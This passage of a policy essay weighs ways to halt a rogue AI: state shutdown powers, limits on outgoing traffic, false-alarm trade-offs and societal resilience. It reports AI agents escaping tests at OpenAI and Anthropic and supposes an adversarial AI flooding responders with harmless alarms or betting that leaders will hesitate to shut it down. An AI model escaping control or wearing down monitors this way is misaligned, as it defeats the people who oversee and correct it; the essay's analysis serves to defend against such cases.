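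Their recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power when a company refuses to act, and that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The new deadline is a big improvement, but it is still twice as long as the escape in the example took.

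None of this is in force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority." The recommended power, like the federal bill, concerns companies' own models. It would fill a gap in the second and third steps of the ladder that Colgan and colleagues describe, but it would not help with the later steps, which involve cutting off a building whose operator won't cooperate.

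In September, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligences created in the United States. This is a fair point, since a British order can't switch off an American data center. But it is a weaker reason for having no switch at all, because a rogue AI could also run on servers in Britain, which Britain is best placed to turn off.

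None of the proposals described so far would let officials stop a copy on a stranger's machine. Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that chips could be designed to need a new authorization message every minute. That would stop a stolen copy only if it ran on such chips.

### Prevention, and its limits

Before an emergency, money and effort can go toward three things: keeping an AI from getting out, stopping it quickly, and preparing society to withstand the shutdown.

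The timing example favors prevention. Capping outgoing traffic gained more time than any improvement in detecting or deciding, and it requires no action from officials on the day. Prevention is also the only one of the three that avoids the swarm and the entrenched AI altogether, the cases where destroying the main facility does little or no good.

Gruetzemacher argues for a second line of prevention that would work even after an AI has escaped, based on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around. For example, every large power plant could have a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass by hacking, and restarting the plant would take two people on site. The aim is to make recovery possible, even if extremely costly, in situations where it would otherwise be impossible.

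Prevention has already failed at companies with skilled security staff and every reason to get it right. AI agents got out of tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Prevention also doesn't help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because no one can recall them. A government that spent everything on prevention would have no plan for responding when it failed.

### Fast response and false alarms

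Acting quickly is a sensible precaution when the action is small. Pausing one agent causes almost no disruption, and in the second case there is no copy at 18 hours but there is one by 30.

The danger is that people, or an automatic switch, will act on a false alarm. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent damage D if the threat is real, and p is the probability that it is real. Acting is worthwhile on average if

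p × D > C, or p > C ÷ D.

If taking a model offline for a day costs $10 million and might prevent $1 billion in damage, officials should act on a 1 percent chance. If disconnecting a country costs $50 billion and might prevent $60 billion in damage, they should be at least 83 percent sure before acting. Gruetzemacher would allow each class of response only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would do, so officials would have to be almost certain. For Class 2, he does ask for extremely high confidence, but he admits that officials may not be able to get it quickly.

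Most alarms would be false, because real escapes are rare. A monitor that checks 100,000 agents a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise 100 false alarms a day. If there were one real escape a year, responders would see 36,500 false alarms for each real one. The company could pause 100 agents a day for half an hour each, but it couldn't cut power to the data center that often, because customers such as hospitals would be unable to rely on the service.

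This is a good reason to make narrow measures automatic and leave broad ones to people. It also counts a little against Gruetzemacher's rule that a broken circuit breaker should leave the AI disconnected, because every fault in the breaker then becomes a false alarm. That is tolerable for a chatbot but less so for software that runs a hospital's pharmacy.

People who see too many false alarms start dismissing real ones. In June, OpenAI's responders let a test continue after a genuine alert. An adversarial AI could try to encourage this by setting off harmless alarms until nobody took any alarm seriously.

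For governments, the worst false alarm may be detecting a real attack but blaming the wrong attacker. In RAND's exercise, an AI program carried out the attack, but players who blamed China wanted to prepare for war.

### Making a shutdown bearable

Resilience means being able to get through a shutdown, with food stocks, medicines, backup communications and power for essential services. Gruetzemacher gives food a high priority, partly because researchers have already studied how to feed people in a global catastrophe. He writes that no country has yet acted on that work.

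He argues that resilience makes the other measures more credible. A president who expects a week without networks to kill thousands of people will hesitate to order a shutdown, and a capable AI may count on that. If hospitals and food suppliers can manage for a week, the president is more likely to give the order, and the AI has more reason to doubt it would succeed. The same preparations help in a storm, a war or an ordinary cyberattack, so the money isn't wasted even if no AI ever goes rogue.

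Gruetzemacher also says resilience is politically tractable and could start immediately. That may be true of the first steps, but the whole program is enormous. He admits it is unclear which organization could manage the technical side, and that many of the measures would achieve little unless most countries adopted them. Resilience also doesn't stop the AI, and a country could spend decades preparing for a shutdown without learning which machines to shut down.

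Resilience lowers the certainty officials need before disconnecting a country, which is mostly helpful. If preparation cuts the cost of disconnection from $50 billion to $15 billion, the probability that the threat is real needs to be only 25 percent, rather than 83 percent, to justify it. Officials could then act while they were still unsure, which is probably the only time acting would work. They would also be wrong more often, and the public would have to put up with several unnecessary shutdowns for every one that was needed.
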